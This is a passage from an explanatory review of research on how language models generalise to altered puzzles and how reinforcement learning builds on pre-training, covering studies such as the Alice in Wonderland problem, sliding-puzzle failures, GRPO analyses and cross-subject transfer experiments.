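- **Llama 3.1** did well with Latin and Greek letters but not with symbols, and its analogy scores followed the same pattern. Difficulty with positions could explain its failures.
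- **GPT-4o** did well with both Latin and Greek letters, yet scored 22 points lower on Greek analogies than on Latin ones.
- **Claude 3.5** did well in all three alphabets, but its analogy score still fell from 68% to 46%.

Claude 3.5 could therefore find a neighbouring symbol when asked, but often failed when it also had to infer that the puzzle required this. With only ten tokens, it had to do both without writing out the steps. The failure resembles that of the small transformers that had learned two facts separately but could not combine them in a single pass, although nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

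The reply by Webb and colleagues refutes the claim that GPT-4 could solve analogies only by imitating puzzles in its training data. It does not show that counting was the only problem, and its evidence comes from one model.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Scores can also vary greatly when no rule changes. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a short question called the Alice in Wonderland problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister. The most tempting mistake is to forget Alice and answer M.

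They used four versions with different numbers:

| Version | Alice's siblings | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 |

In 60 attempts at each version, the June 2023 release of GPT-4 was almost always wrong on version 3 and almost always right on version 4. This happened whether the prompt asked it to think carefully, gave no such advice or allowed only a final answer. Averaged over the versions, GPT-4o (May 2024) was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models of the time scored below 40%, and several never gave a correct answer.

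The researchers then kept the description of the family and changed the question, to check whether the models lacked some basic skill.

| Question | Answer | Skill it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Understanding family relations |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Choosing and doing the addition |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl |

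Models that almost always failed the original question did well on these, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The question about girls is the most informative because it has the same answer as the original. The models could count Alice among the girls, but often left her out when the question asked about her brother.

Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models did not recognise the four versions as the same problem. The swings are good evidence that something irrelevant affected the answers, but they don't show what it was. The versions differ in wording as well as numbers. Two mention the brothers first, two mention the sisters first, and some contain a singular "brother" or "sister". Varying these features one at a time would show which of them affect the answers.

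The researchers describe the problem as easy for adults and arguably even for children. That is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the human scores on letter strings, since people in a hurry may also forget to count Alice. It would be more useful to test whether the same people who solve version 4 fail on version 3.

These results also make changed-rule tests harder to interpret. If a model's score can move from near 0% to near 100% with no change of rule, a drop after a rule change may be partly due to the particular numbers or wording. A reliable test therefore needs many examples of both the usual and the changed version.

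### Success on the published version

The problem became public in 2024, and some later models solved it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, almost always solved the original and a version with Bob in place of Alice. But it did very badly on a related problem in which Alice and Bob are siblings. In one version, Alice has 3 sisters, Bob has 6 brothers, and the model must find how many brothers Alice has. The answer is 7, because Bob is also her brother.

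Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original problem had entered the model's training data. To test the effect of this, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on versions of the original. Its accuracy rose from near 0% to near 100% on most of them, but it still did poorly on the problem with Alice and Bob. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation.

The experiment shows only that leaked examples could have produced Claude's results. The original appeared in May 2024, about a month before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which left little time for it to enter the training data. Claude may instead have been better at one wording than the other.

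Models trained to write long chains of thought did better, but many were still unstable. For these models, the researchers replaced siblings with friends. In this version, Alice has male and female friends who are all friends with one another, and the question is how many female friends one of the male friends has.

| Model | Problem about friends | MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) |
|---|---|---|
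| s1.1-32B | 69.8% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.8% | 97.3% |
| o1-mini | 52.9% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.3% | 94.3% |

All four models were released between September 2024 and early 2025. The last, a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning from its own larger model, solved most of the harder problems but almost none of these. o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on this and two longer problems, with little variation. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that their training data included similar questions.

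### Stored templates

One explanation for all these failures is that models solve a new problem by retrieving a similar one. In April 2025, the writer Kaj Sotala collected examples in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*. The clearest was a variant of a familiar sliding puzzle, which usually has eight numbered tiles and one gap. Sotala's version had six named pieces and three gaps. A piece could move up, down, left or right into a gap, and the task was to reach the target arrangement in as few moves as possible.

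| Start | | | Target | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Leaf | (gap) | Snake | Star | Flower |
| Bell | Snake | Star | (gap) | Sun | (gap) |
| (gap) | Flower | (gap) | Leaf | (gap) | Bell |

The shortest solution takes 15 moves. The pieces are 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 squares from their targets, so no solution can be shorter, and an online solver found one of that length.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it had checked its answer several times, but it moved Snake into a square that Flower occupied, and pieces vanished from its diagrams and came back. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each moved a piece diagonally at least once. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution and called it minimal without justification.

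Yet when Sotala began by asking how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude named an algorithm for finding the shortest solution. He then gave it the same puzzle, and it wrote a program that found the 15 moves. Sotala reports that models can often describe the right method when asked, but do not use it when they are simply given the problem.

He explains this with an idea from the writer Thane Ruthenis. On this view, a model finds the stored problem, or template, that best matches the new one, fills in the details and solves the filled-in template. A person may also start from a familiar problem, but then adjusts it until it fits the actual one. Ruthenis accepts that a large enough collection of templates would give the same results as this adjustment, but argues that building one would take an impractical amount of computation.

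Sotala found similar errors in fiction. When he asked Claude for ideas about two federal agents investigating a haunted hospital, it suggested that they pose as health inspectors to get in. The agents didn't need a disguise because they could use their own legal authority, and Claude agreed when he pointed this out. The disguise is common in detective stories, and Claude seems to have suggested it without taking the details of this story into account.

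This explanation fits many of the failures, but almost any mistake can look afterwards like use of the wrong template. Sotala did not count how often each model failed. He also lists other possible causes, including poor spatial reasoning, which would explain the vanishing pieces equally well. One reader tried the puzzle by writing only text, without drawing or copying. The reader repeatedly lost track of the pieces but noticed the mistakes and eventually found a 15-move solution.

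### Habits left over from pre-training

A narrower explanation is that models memorise the answers to famous problems in pre-training and that later training does not fully remove them. For example, in a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. If someone changes the riddle to state that the surgeon is the boy's father, a model may still answer that the surgeon is his mother.

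Pre-training data contains many copies of the original riddle and few altered ones, so training does little to teach the model when the famous answer does not apply. The model may then give that answer even though it could easily work out the correct one. Similarly, an experienced driver in a car with reversed steering would still turn the wheel the wrong way out of habit, despite knowing that the controls are reversed.

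If models can only adapt stored templates, they should struggle with any problem that is far from all of those templates. If old habits cause the failures, the failures should be concentrated on altered versions of famous problems, and an equally difficult problem with no famous original should be easier. Researchers could test these explanations by making the same change to a famous riddle and to an obscure one.

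The evidence so far does not favour one explanation in every case. The habit explanation fits Gemini's return to F = ma in Zhang's altered physical worlds. It fits the sliding puzzle less well, because a habit of moving diagonally would not come from the ordinary puzzle. The failures on lists of symbols also seem to happen more because the symbols lack a familiar order than because the model applies a wrong one.

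Habits interfere with human reasoning too. One commenter on Sotala's post notes that people who learn to solve a puzzle often fail to apply what they learned when the puzzle's names and appearance change. The children and adults in the letter-string study did transfer their skill, but they were told plainly that they would be solving the same kind of puzzle again.

### Solving the sliding puzzle with a program

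Readers of Sotala's post soon reported that o1 and o3 had solved the sliding puzzle by writing a breadth-first search. Such a program looks at every position it can reach in one move, then every new position it can reach in two, and so on until it finds the target. There are at most 60,480 ways to arrange six different pieces on nine squares, which is too many to write out but few enough for a computer to search easily. Another reader found that o4-mini also gave 15 moves and a valid sequence. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the same algorithm but did not run it, and wrongly answered 23.

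A model's tendency to use code seems to have mattered more than its age. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, which both failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also succeeded after Sotala's general question led it to write a program. As with GPT-4 on shuffled alphabets, a model that could not reliably track a list or a board in its own text could use a program to do so.

These solutions show that the models could choose a suitable method without a hint, but not that they had become better at following the positions themselves. The same approach would not help with the haunted hospital, because there is no obvious program to write for it.

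Sotala had been about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture. He later cut this to at most 30%, which he attributed to a discussion with a commenter rather than to the solved puzzle. In that discussion, he considered how further training might address each kind of failure. For example, a model could learn to check whether anything it had written was unrealistic or contradicted an earlier detail. Since models often recognised their mistakes when he pointed them out, he concluded that such checks might fix nearly all of them.

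Sotala had also said in advance that success on his examples would not change his mind, because developers could train a model on any task they had read about. This is a reasonable precaution against leaked test problems, but it makes his broader claim hard to test. One commenter objected that sceptics have often named something language models cannot do, and the next models have then done it. Sotala replied that the opposite prediction has failed just as regularly, since each new model still makes surprising errors.

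Both observations can be true. To measure progress, researchers would need to write a varied set of simple tasks, keep them private and give them to each new model. If the share of failures falls steadily, the sceptics' examples are mostly temporary. If it stays the same while scores on public tests rise, the gains come largely from training on familiar tasks. Individual reports are not enough to tell which is happening. In August 2025, for example, a commenter found that GPT-5 still lost at tic-tac-toe to a simple double threat, but the version that reasons at length blocked it.

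### Block-stacking in disguise

Researchers have also tested models on two versions of block-stacking problems. The ordinary version describes some coloured blocks and the moves allowed, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. The model has to list the moves that lead to a given arrangement. The obfuscated version replaces the words for blocks and actions with unrelated words or random strings. The rules stay the same, so a correct plan for one version, once translated, is correct for the other.

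*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, cites this as some of the strongest evidence against general reasoning in language models. Larger models were better at the ordinary problems, but even the largest solved almost none of the obfuscated ones. This suggested that the models had learned from examples about blocks and could not recognise the same structure when the problems didn't mention blocks.

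Another weakness of the test, according to the essay, is that some obfuscated prompts are hard to read. Some use English words in ways that English does not allow, such as saying that one object can "feast" another. Others replace ordinary words with strings like "aqcjuuehivl8auwt", which would make the prompts almost incomprehensible to people too. A fairer version would use invented words that behave like English nouns and verbs. Without human scores on the same text, a failure could reflect difficulty reading the problem as much as difficulty planning.

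Four months later, the essay's author added an update reporting that OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024 and trained to reason at length, did much better on both the ordinary and the obfuscated problems. The author took this as significant evidence that language models can reason generally. The result is at least evidence against the view that they can plan only when the words are familiar. It is unclear from the update how much of the performance gap between the two versions remained.

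In a review 18 months after the original essay, the author wrote that nearly all of the essay's most persuasive sceptical evidence had stopped applying to the leading models within four months of its publication. In later experiments, the author found that language models could work out the rules of small invented scientific worlds, but only up to a certain complexity and not very reliably.

### How current the evidence is

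Almost all the scores above come from models released between 2023 and early 2025, even when the studies were published in 2026. They are not estimates of how the leading models of October 2026 would perform, since those models can write far longer chains of thought and often run code. The closest evidence on models from 2026 is Zhang's test of altered physical laws, in which some answers still relied on familiar physics.

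Repeating the older tests on current models would be straightforward, but the published questions may now be in the training data, so researchers can generate new alphabets, family problems and invented vocabularies instead. They could then test each model with and without code, on both the usual and the changed version, and give the same problems to people. The score with code matters most to a user who needs correct answers, while the score without it is more useful for finding out what the network itself has learned.

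## How much pre-training must contain before reinforcement learning can extend it

Some of the models that did best on altered puzzles, such as o1-preview, were trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use abilities from pre-training more reliably. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared such models with their base models, the versions before reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but their advantage shrank when each model had many attempts, which suggests that the base models could already solve the same problems occasionally. However, Yuan and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning taught models to apply new combinations of string functions that the base model could not handle.

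Zhang and colleagues argue that these findings come from different kinds of problems. In December 2025, they tested this on small transformers trained on data they had generated themselves.

### One calculation in two stories

Each problem in the paper starts as a graph of dependent quantities, which a template turns into a story about a zoo, a school system or a film festival. In the example below, the school version simplifies one of these problems, and the zoo version gives the same quantities other names.

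| School story | Zoo story | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Westhaven has 3 high schools, as many elementary schools as high schools, and 2 medical schools. | South Zoo has 3 lions, as many elephants as lions, and 2 bears. | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 |
| Brightford has 2 high schools, 3 elementary schools, and as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools. | Cedar Valley has 2 lions, 3 elephants, and as many bears as South Zoo has animals. | 2 + 3 + 8 = 13 |
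| How many schools does Brightford have? | How many animals does Cedar Valley have? | 13 |

The researchers could test longer calculations separately from new stories. Adding a third city would increase the number of operations within the same story, and replacing schools with animals changes only the story.

Both versions leave out the fact that the total is the sum of the three kinds. Many of the generated problems omit such steps, so solving them requires knowing what the words in the story imply about the arithmetic.

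### Problems just beyond the pre-training range

In the main experiment on longer calculations, pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, told in all three stories. Zhang and colleagues then trained copies of the model on about 200,000 problems each, using a common reinforcement learning algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model made six attempts at each problem, and GRPO made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

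On new problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a single attempt but never raised pass@128. The base model could already solve nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts. On longer problems, the result depended on the training data. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points. It also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which had appeared in neither stage of training. When the researchers trained on problems with 7 to 10 or 17 to 20 operations, the reward stopped rising.

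This is because GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same problem, and if all six attempts receive the same reward, there is nothing to compare. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, 74% of groups of six attempts include both a success and a failure. At a success rate of 0.1% or 99.9%, only 0.6% do. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend training on problems that a model usually fails on a single attempt but sometimes solves when given many, and choosing new problems as the model improves.

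They also varied the share of pre-training problems that were near the top of the pre-training difficulty range. When these made up 20% of the data, reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations produced its largest gain, raising pass@128 by more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. A larger share produced an even better final model, but more of its ability came from pre-training. A large gain from reinforcement learning can therefore indicate incomplete pre-training.

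Zhang and colleagues call an increase in pass@128 a true gain in capability, but the choice of 128 attempts is arbitrary. A base model that solves a problem in 0.01% of attempts has about a 1% chance of solving it within 128 attempts and a 63% chance within 10,000. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning made some problems solvable in practice, but not that the base model had no chance of solving them.

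### The minimum exposure to a new story

For the tests on new stories, the pre-training data consisted mostly of zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. In the main version, any school problems had only two operations. The model could learn long calculations from the zoo problems and school vocabulary from the short school problems, but the pre-training data contained no long school problems. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems of all lengths.

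The model failed to generalise to longer school problems when school problems made up none or 0.1% of the pre-training data. It succeeded when they made up 1% or 10%, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. Two further experiments changed the content of the school problems or how many appeared during reinforcement learning.

| School problems in pre-training | School problems in reinforcement learning | Performance on school problems |
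|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Fails to generalise |
| 0.1%, with two operations | 50% | Fails to generalise |
| 1%, with two operations | 50% | Generalises well |
| 10%, with two operations | 50% | Generalises well |
| 1%, with two operations | 0% or 1% | Little transfer |
| 1%, with two operations | 10% | Pass@128 rises by more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, with 2 to 20 operations | None | Substantial transfer |

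The threshold for two-operation problems lies between 0.1% and 1%, but the researchers tested no shares in that range. The threshold also depends on what the examples contain. A share of 0.1% was enough when the school problems covered all lengths, even though reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. When pre-training contained only the shortest school problems, reinforcement learning had to include longer ones, and somewhere between 1% and 10% of its data was enough.

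It is unclear how to apply these percentages to large models. In this experiment, 1% of pre-training was about 100 million tokens. A much larger corpus might contain that many tokens on a subject even if they made up far less than 1% of the total. Nobody has shown whether the share or the number of tokens matters more.

The failure at 0% is also weak evidence about how web-trained models handle everyday stories. A model trained from scratch without school problems has no data showing what a medical school is, or that it counts towards a city's total. Web data includes text about schools, even if it lacks a particular kind of puzzle about them. The threshold is more relevant to specialist subjects and private notations that hardly appear in the training data.

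Zhang and colleagues checked whether the models were only copying calculations from zoo problems by comparing the structures of correct school solutions with those of the zoo problems. Solutions with up to 10 operations mostly repeated structures from the zoo problems, but longer solutions more often had new ones, especially when pre-training had included more school problems.

### Dividing computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning

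Mid-training can prepare a model for problems it rarely solves. Zhang and colleagues gave the model worked examples with 11 to 14 operations, mixed with some shorter ones, before reinforcement learning on the same range. To compare the two stages fairly, they estimated that one reinforcement learning problem takes as much computation as 20,480 tokens of mid-training, largely because the model writes six attempts and then learns from them.

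With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Using 20% of the computation for reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while using 80% gave the best on those with 15 to 20. With more total computation, however, reinforcement learning alone reached the highest pass@128 on the longest problems.

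Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised single-attempt accuracy on the longest problems by another 4% to 5%. Rewarding steps discourages the kind of shortcut that Prabhudesai and colleagues removed from their physics questions.

### Rare worked solutions among short answers

Pre-training data can also contain everything a model needs to solve a problem without teaching it to do so reliably. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) studies this using data where most examples give only a short answer and a few give a full worked solution.

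The task is to multiply a list of numbers, each of which is 1 or −1. For the list 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, the short answer is −1. The worked solution gives the running product at each position: 1, −1, 1, 1, −1. Each step needs only one multiplication. To give the short answer directly, a model has to take every number into account at once, because changing any one reverses the answer. Neural networks need an enormous number of examples to learn to do this for long lists.

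The researchers trained a small transformer on lists of 50 numbers, with worked solutions in 25% of the examples. After more than 10 million examples, it could write correct worked solutions but did so only about 25% of the time, matching the training data. Otherwise it guessed a short answer, which was right half the time. When they made it always choose the most likely token, it gave only short answers and scored about 50%.

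In 100 typical outputs, all 25 worked solutions begin with the first number in the list, and so do about half of the 75 short answers, by chance. Of the outputs that begin this way, 25 continue and about 37 stop, so after writing the first number the model is more likely to stop. Continuing becomes more likely than stopping only when worked solutions make up more than a third of the data. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this threshold for a simplified model and also observed it in transformers.

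Reinforcement learning changes the proportions because worked solutions are right more often than guesses. Suppose we keep only the correct outputs and train on them again. All 25 worked solutions remain, but only 37.5 of the short answers do, so the share of worked solutions rises from 25% to 40%. This is above one third, and the model now writes out its steps and answers correctly. In general, a share p becomes

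2p / (1 + p)

after each round. Starting from 5%, the share rises to 9.5%, 17.4%, 29.6% and then 45.7%, so four rounds are enough. The model writes longer answers after this training because longer answers earn more reward.

The one-third threshold applies to pre-training alone. With reinforcement learning, worked solutions can be much rarer, but the model must still produce some correct ones. When Tsilivis and colleagues started reinforcement learning too early, the model's answers sometimes became longer without becoming correct. For short lists of 11 or 12 numbers, pre-training alone eventually succeeded, so the obstacle was the amount of data needed rather than the size of the network.

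They saw similar behaviour in less artificial tasks. A transformer that multiplied five-digit numbers went from almost no correct answers to almost all correct after reinforcement learning. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with worked solutions for only 5% of the examples. Reinforcement learning quickly brought it to the accuracy of a model fine-tuned with worked solutions for every example. It then improved further, producing solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning data. They suggest that the model first recovered what fine-tuning had taught and then drew on its original pre-training.

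### The argument that GRPO only reweights existing answers

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, argue that amplification of this kind is all GRPO can do. They analyse a standard objective that rewards correct answers and penalises a model for moving away from its base model. If Q is the base model's probability of answering a problem correctly, the best possible trained model answers it correctly with probability

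aQ / (1 − Q + aQ), where a = e^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a, and leaves the relative probabilities of different correct answers unchanged. For example, with a = 20:

| Success rate of base model | Success rate after training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.02 |
| 1% | 17% | 16 |
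| 18% | 81% | 63 |
| 90% | 99.4% | 9 |

Reinforcement learning has no effect if the base model has no chance of success. The gain is largest at an intermediate success rate, here around 18%, and shrinks as the base model's success rate approaches 100%. This matches the finding that reinforcement learning helps most with problems slightly beyond the pre-training range, although Ni and colleagues describe its effect as sharpening existing biases rather than extending ability.

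A language model rarely gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but the probability of a long correct solution can be tiny. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, it gets all 20 right in about one attempt in a million. Ni and colleagues conclude that GRPO cannot discover solutions whose initial probability is negligible.

In one experiment, researchers pre-trained small transformers on letter strings much like those of Zhao and colleagues, and varied how much pre-training overlapped with the target task. Reinforcement learning with GRPO improved out-of-distribution performance only when the overlap was substantial.

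Gains in larger models also varied by subject. GRPO raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B by 31.2% on a mathematics test and by 5.2% on PharmDB, a clinical test. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 1.4% and 16.7%. Different pre-training could explain this, but so could instruction tuning, which the Llama model had already undergone and the Qwen base model had not.

### The proof that final answers can teach stepwise reasoning

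*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In its task, the prompt lists the links of two separate chains in any order and names a starting point. The model must name the last point of the chain containing that starting point. It can write intermediate points, but it receives a reward only for the final answer.

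Suppose one chain is A → B → C → D and the starting point is A. An efficient model writes B, C and D. A model could also move back and forth along the chain until it happened to reach D, and it would get the same reward for the right answer. The researchers prove that training still leads to the efficient method, as long as a fixed share of the training problems start close to the end of a chain. The trained model then solves problems from any starting point, including ones much further from the end than in those training problems.

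Simple problems matter because a reward gives little information about the steps in a long series. If the model starts next to the end of a chain, one step forward earns the reward, so training makes forward steps more likely. If it starts far away, it will almost certainly jump to an unrelated point along the way. It is then equally likely to finish on either chain, so the reward no longer depends on whether its earlier steps were good. When every training problem starts far from the end, the model barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with chain length.

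The proof makes strong assumptions:

- The model is a transformer with one simplified layer, and training changes only some of its weights.
- The model already steps forward more often than backward, and sometimes switches chains.
- Training follows the exact average reward instead of estimating it from a limited number of attempts.
- The training problems are either very close to the end of a chain or far from it, with none in between.

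Ran-Milo and colleagues relaxed several of these assumptions in experiments, and the main result held. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which each variable depends on others, and tested it on the hardest systems, level 15.

| Training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training only on easier problems worked far better than training on problems exactly like the test, and the in-distribution test gave the worst result in this case. To check whether variety alone explained the gain, the researchers compared training sets with the same number of difficulty levels, and the sets with simple problems still did much better. However, training only on very simple problems failed.

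### Why the two proofs are compatible

The conclusions sound opposed, but the proofs analyse different things.

| | Ni and colleagues | Ran-Milo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they analyse | The best possible result for each problem separately | The course of training on many problems |
| Penalty for moving away from the base model | Yes | No |
| Type of model | Any | One simplified layer |
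| Ability before training | May be zero | A slight preference for forward steps |

Both results require the model to have some initial ability. They differ mainly in whether training on one problem can help with another. The formula from Ni and colleagues treats each problem separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all of them.

Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right 60% of the time. It will solve a 20-step problem in only about 0.004% of attempts, so training directly on 20-step problems would rarely produce a success. If training on short problems raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will solve the 20-step problem 82% of the time. This counts as amplification, because the base model could already write that solution. But the success rate has increased more than 20,000 times, and for a user the ability is new.

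The penalty in the formula may also be too weak to matter. Zhang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001. If we treat this as β, a is e^1000, and the best possible model would solve almost any problem that the base model had a tiny chance of solving. This estimate is rough because software applies the penalty in somewhat different ways, but the main obstacle seems to be a lack of successful attempts to learn from.

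Whether reinforcement learning creates skills depends on what counts as a skill, so these proofs do not settle the question. If a skill is the ability to take one correct step, the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the model already has, but if it is the ability to finish a long calculation reliably, reinforcement learning can create it from steps learned in pre-training.

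### Harder, combined and strategy-changing mathematics

Competition-style mathematics is a harder test of this pattern. Sun and colleagues built the OMEGA problems from 40 templates in six areas, including algebra, geometry and logic puzzles. To test generalisation to harder problems, they chose training problems that the base model solved less than half the time, which left room to improve. Reinforcement learning helped Qwen models progress from easy to medium problems, but the gains varied greatly between areas and levelled off as the problems became harder.

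This is broadly what the small experiments would predict. It is less obvious why combinations of known skills improved so little. For example, a model that has practised common factors of integers and real roots of polynomials has to find the greatest common divisor of

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4

The polynomials factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is their common factor, x² + 1. But the only real root of the first is 1, and the real roots of the second are 2 and −2. A model that compared only the real roots would wrongly conclude that the polynomials had no common factor. It needs to factor them completely or adapt the method for integers to polynomials. Combining two known methods can therefore require more than applying one after the other.

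Another set of tests calls for a change of strategy. In a training problem, the model must count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by listing cases. In the test, it must count the words of length n that can be made from three different letters with n − 1 copies of each. Listing cases still works for n = 10, but there are 63 ways to divide the ten places among the letters. It is much quicker to count all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 words and subtract the three that use one letter ten times, which leaves 59,046.

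Reinforcement learning barely helped on such problems. It may even have encouraged the slower method of listing cases, because that method earned rewards throughout training. But textbooks often teach counting by subtraction, so it was probably in the Qwen models' pre-training data. If so, the models failed because they didn't choose the method at the right time, not because it was entirely missing from their training data.

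Sun and colleagues add that targeted training data could probably fix many individual failures, but might hide a weakness instead of removing it. However, the experiments with a minimum share of school problems suggest that a small amount of suitable data can let a model use much of what it already knows, though Sun and colleagues did not test this for changes of strategy.

### Training on single skills and on combinations

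Models may struggle with OMEGA's combined problems because they lack practice in combining skills. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* by training one copy of a model on single operations and another on sequences of operations.

The exercises used data structures, which are ways of organising information in a computer. The simplest is a list whose positions are numbered from 0. A single-operation problem might ask a model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined problem might continue by deleting position 0, which leaves [2, 4, 3], and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The model has to keep track of the list because an early mistake carries into later steps.

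In the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested it on lengths up to 30. They compared three kinds of combination.

| Kind of combination | After training on single operations | After training on combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating one operation | Small gain | Clear gain |
| Switching between insertion and deletion | Little or no gain | Clear gain |
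| Combining the results of separate branches | Little gain, with accuracy soon near zero | Much better, but falls sharply on longer problems |

The reverse transfer was easier, since training on combinations preserved or improved performance on single operations. Two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same difference when they had to switch between operations.

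One weakness of the comparison is that the copy trained on combinations got more practice, since both copies received the same number of training steps but a combined problem contains several operations. The extra practice cannot explain the result for separate branches, because all the models were already almost perfect at the single operations.

He and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on errors. If ε is the model's error rate on single operations in training, its probability of failing a combined problem is at most Cε. The factor C depends on how well the single-operation problems cover the situations that arise in the middle of a combined one. With perfect coverage, C equals the number of operations, so a 1% error rate allows a failure rate of up to 30% on a problem with 30 operations. With poorer coverage, the limit is higher, and some situations may never arise in single-operation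 training, such as having to choose between two branches that are both ready for the next operation.

Conversely, a model must usually get the first operation right to solve a combined problem. Its success on combinations is therefore some evidence that it can do single operations, if these resemble the first steps of the combined problems. The bound shows why low error on single operations cannot guarantee success on combinations, but it does not prove that training on single operations must fail.

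This agrees with the school problems, where a model that knew the zoo calculations and the shortest school problems still needed longer school problems during reinforcement learning. It also fits the weak results on OMEGA's combinations, where training used each skill separately. The results on the equations used by Ran-Milo and colleagues are also consistent with this, because the easier training problems included many that combined several steps, and the model failed when it trained only on the simplest.

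He and colleagues found the same difference in a small test on software tools. Training on requests that needed one function call did not generalise well to requests that needed several, whereas training on requests that needed several worked for both. But training on combinations did not teach the model skills it lacked. Performance improved only modestly when new tasks required an unfamiliar operation, such as organising points in several dimensions, or required the model to extract a data structure from a story about clinic appointments.

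## Training on one subject and testing on another

Many developers use mainly mathematics problems to train models to reason, because the problems are precise and a program can check the answers. Most users want help with other things, so the training helps them more if it also improves a model's science, planning or logic. That requires transfer across subjects, not only to harder mathematics.

### Models trained only on mathematics

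Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open-weight models tuned for reasoning. In the latest version of their study, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, they report that most models that succeeded at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other tasks.

Those models differ in size, architecture and training data, so the comparison cannot show why some transferred better than others. The researchers also ran an experiment on one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, using about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer. They trained two other copies to imitate solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with its "thinking" mode on for one copy's solutions and off for the other's. They kept only solutions that reached the right answer.

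| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Imitation, thinking on | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Imitation, thinking off | 32.3% | 44.1% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

Each figure is an average over four benchmarks. "Other reasoning" covers science, programming, planning and medical questions, and the last column includes conversation and instruction following. The second column is recalculated from the individual scores, because the paper gives an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning, but the four scores average 51.0.

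Much of the apparent transfer to other reasoning comes from the planning benchmark, where all three trained copies gained more than 50 points. The average on the other three benchmarks rises from 36.6% to 46.2% after reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5% after imitation with thinking on, and it falls slightly after imitation with thinking off.

Huan and colleagues summarise such results with their Transferability Index, the average relative gain on other tasks as a percentage of the average relative gain on mathematics. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the index is +29.3 for reinforcement learning, −41.2 for imitation with thinking on and −250.2 for imitation with thinking off. The copy with thinking off kept a higher average score than the one with thinking on, 29.0% against 21.1%. Its index is worse because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, which was small for this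 copy. Most of the +29.3 comes from one benchmark of questions about conversations, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, and without it the index would be about 5. The scores themselves support the simpler conclusion that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or slightly improved these other abilities, while imitation damaged them.

### Learning from the model's own solutions

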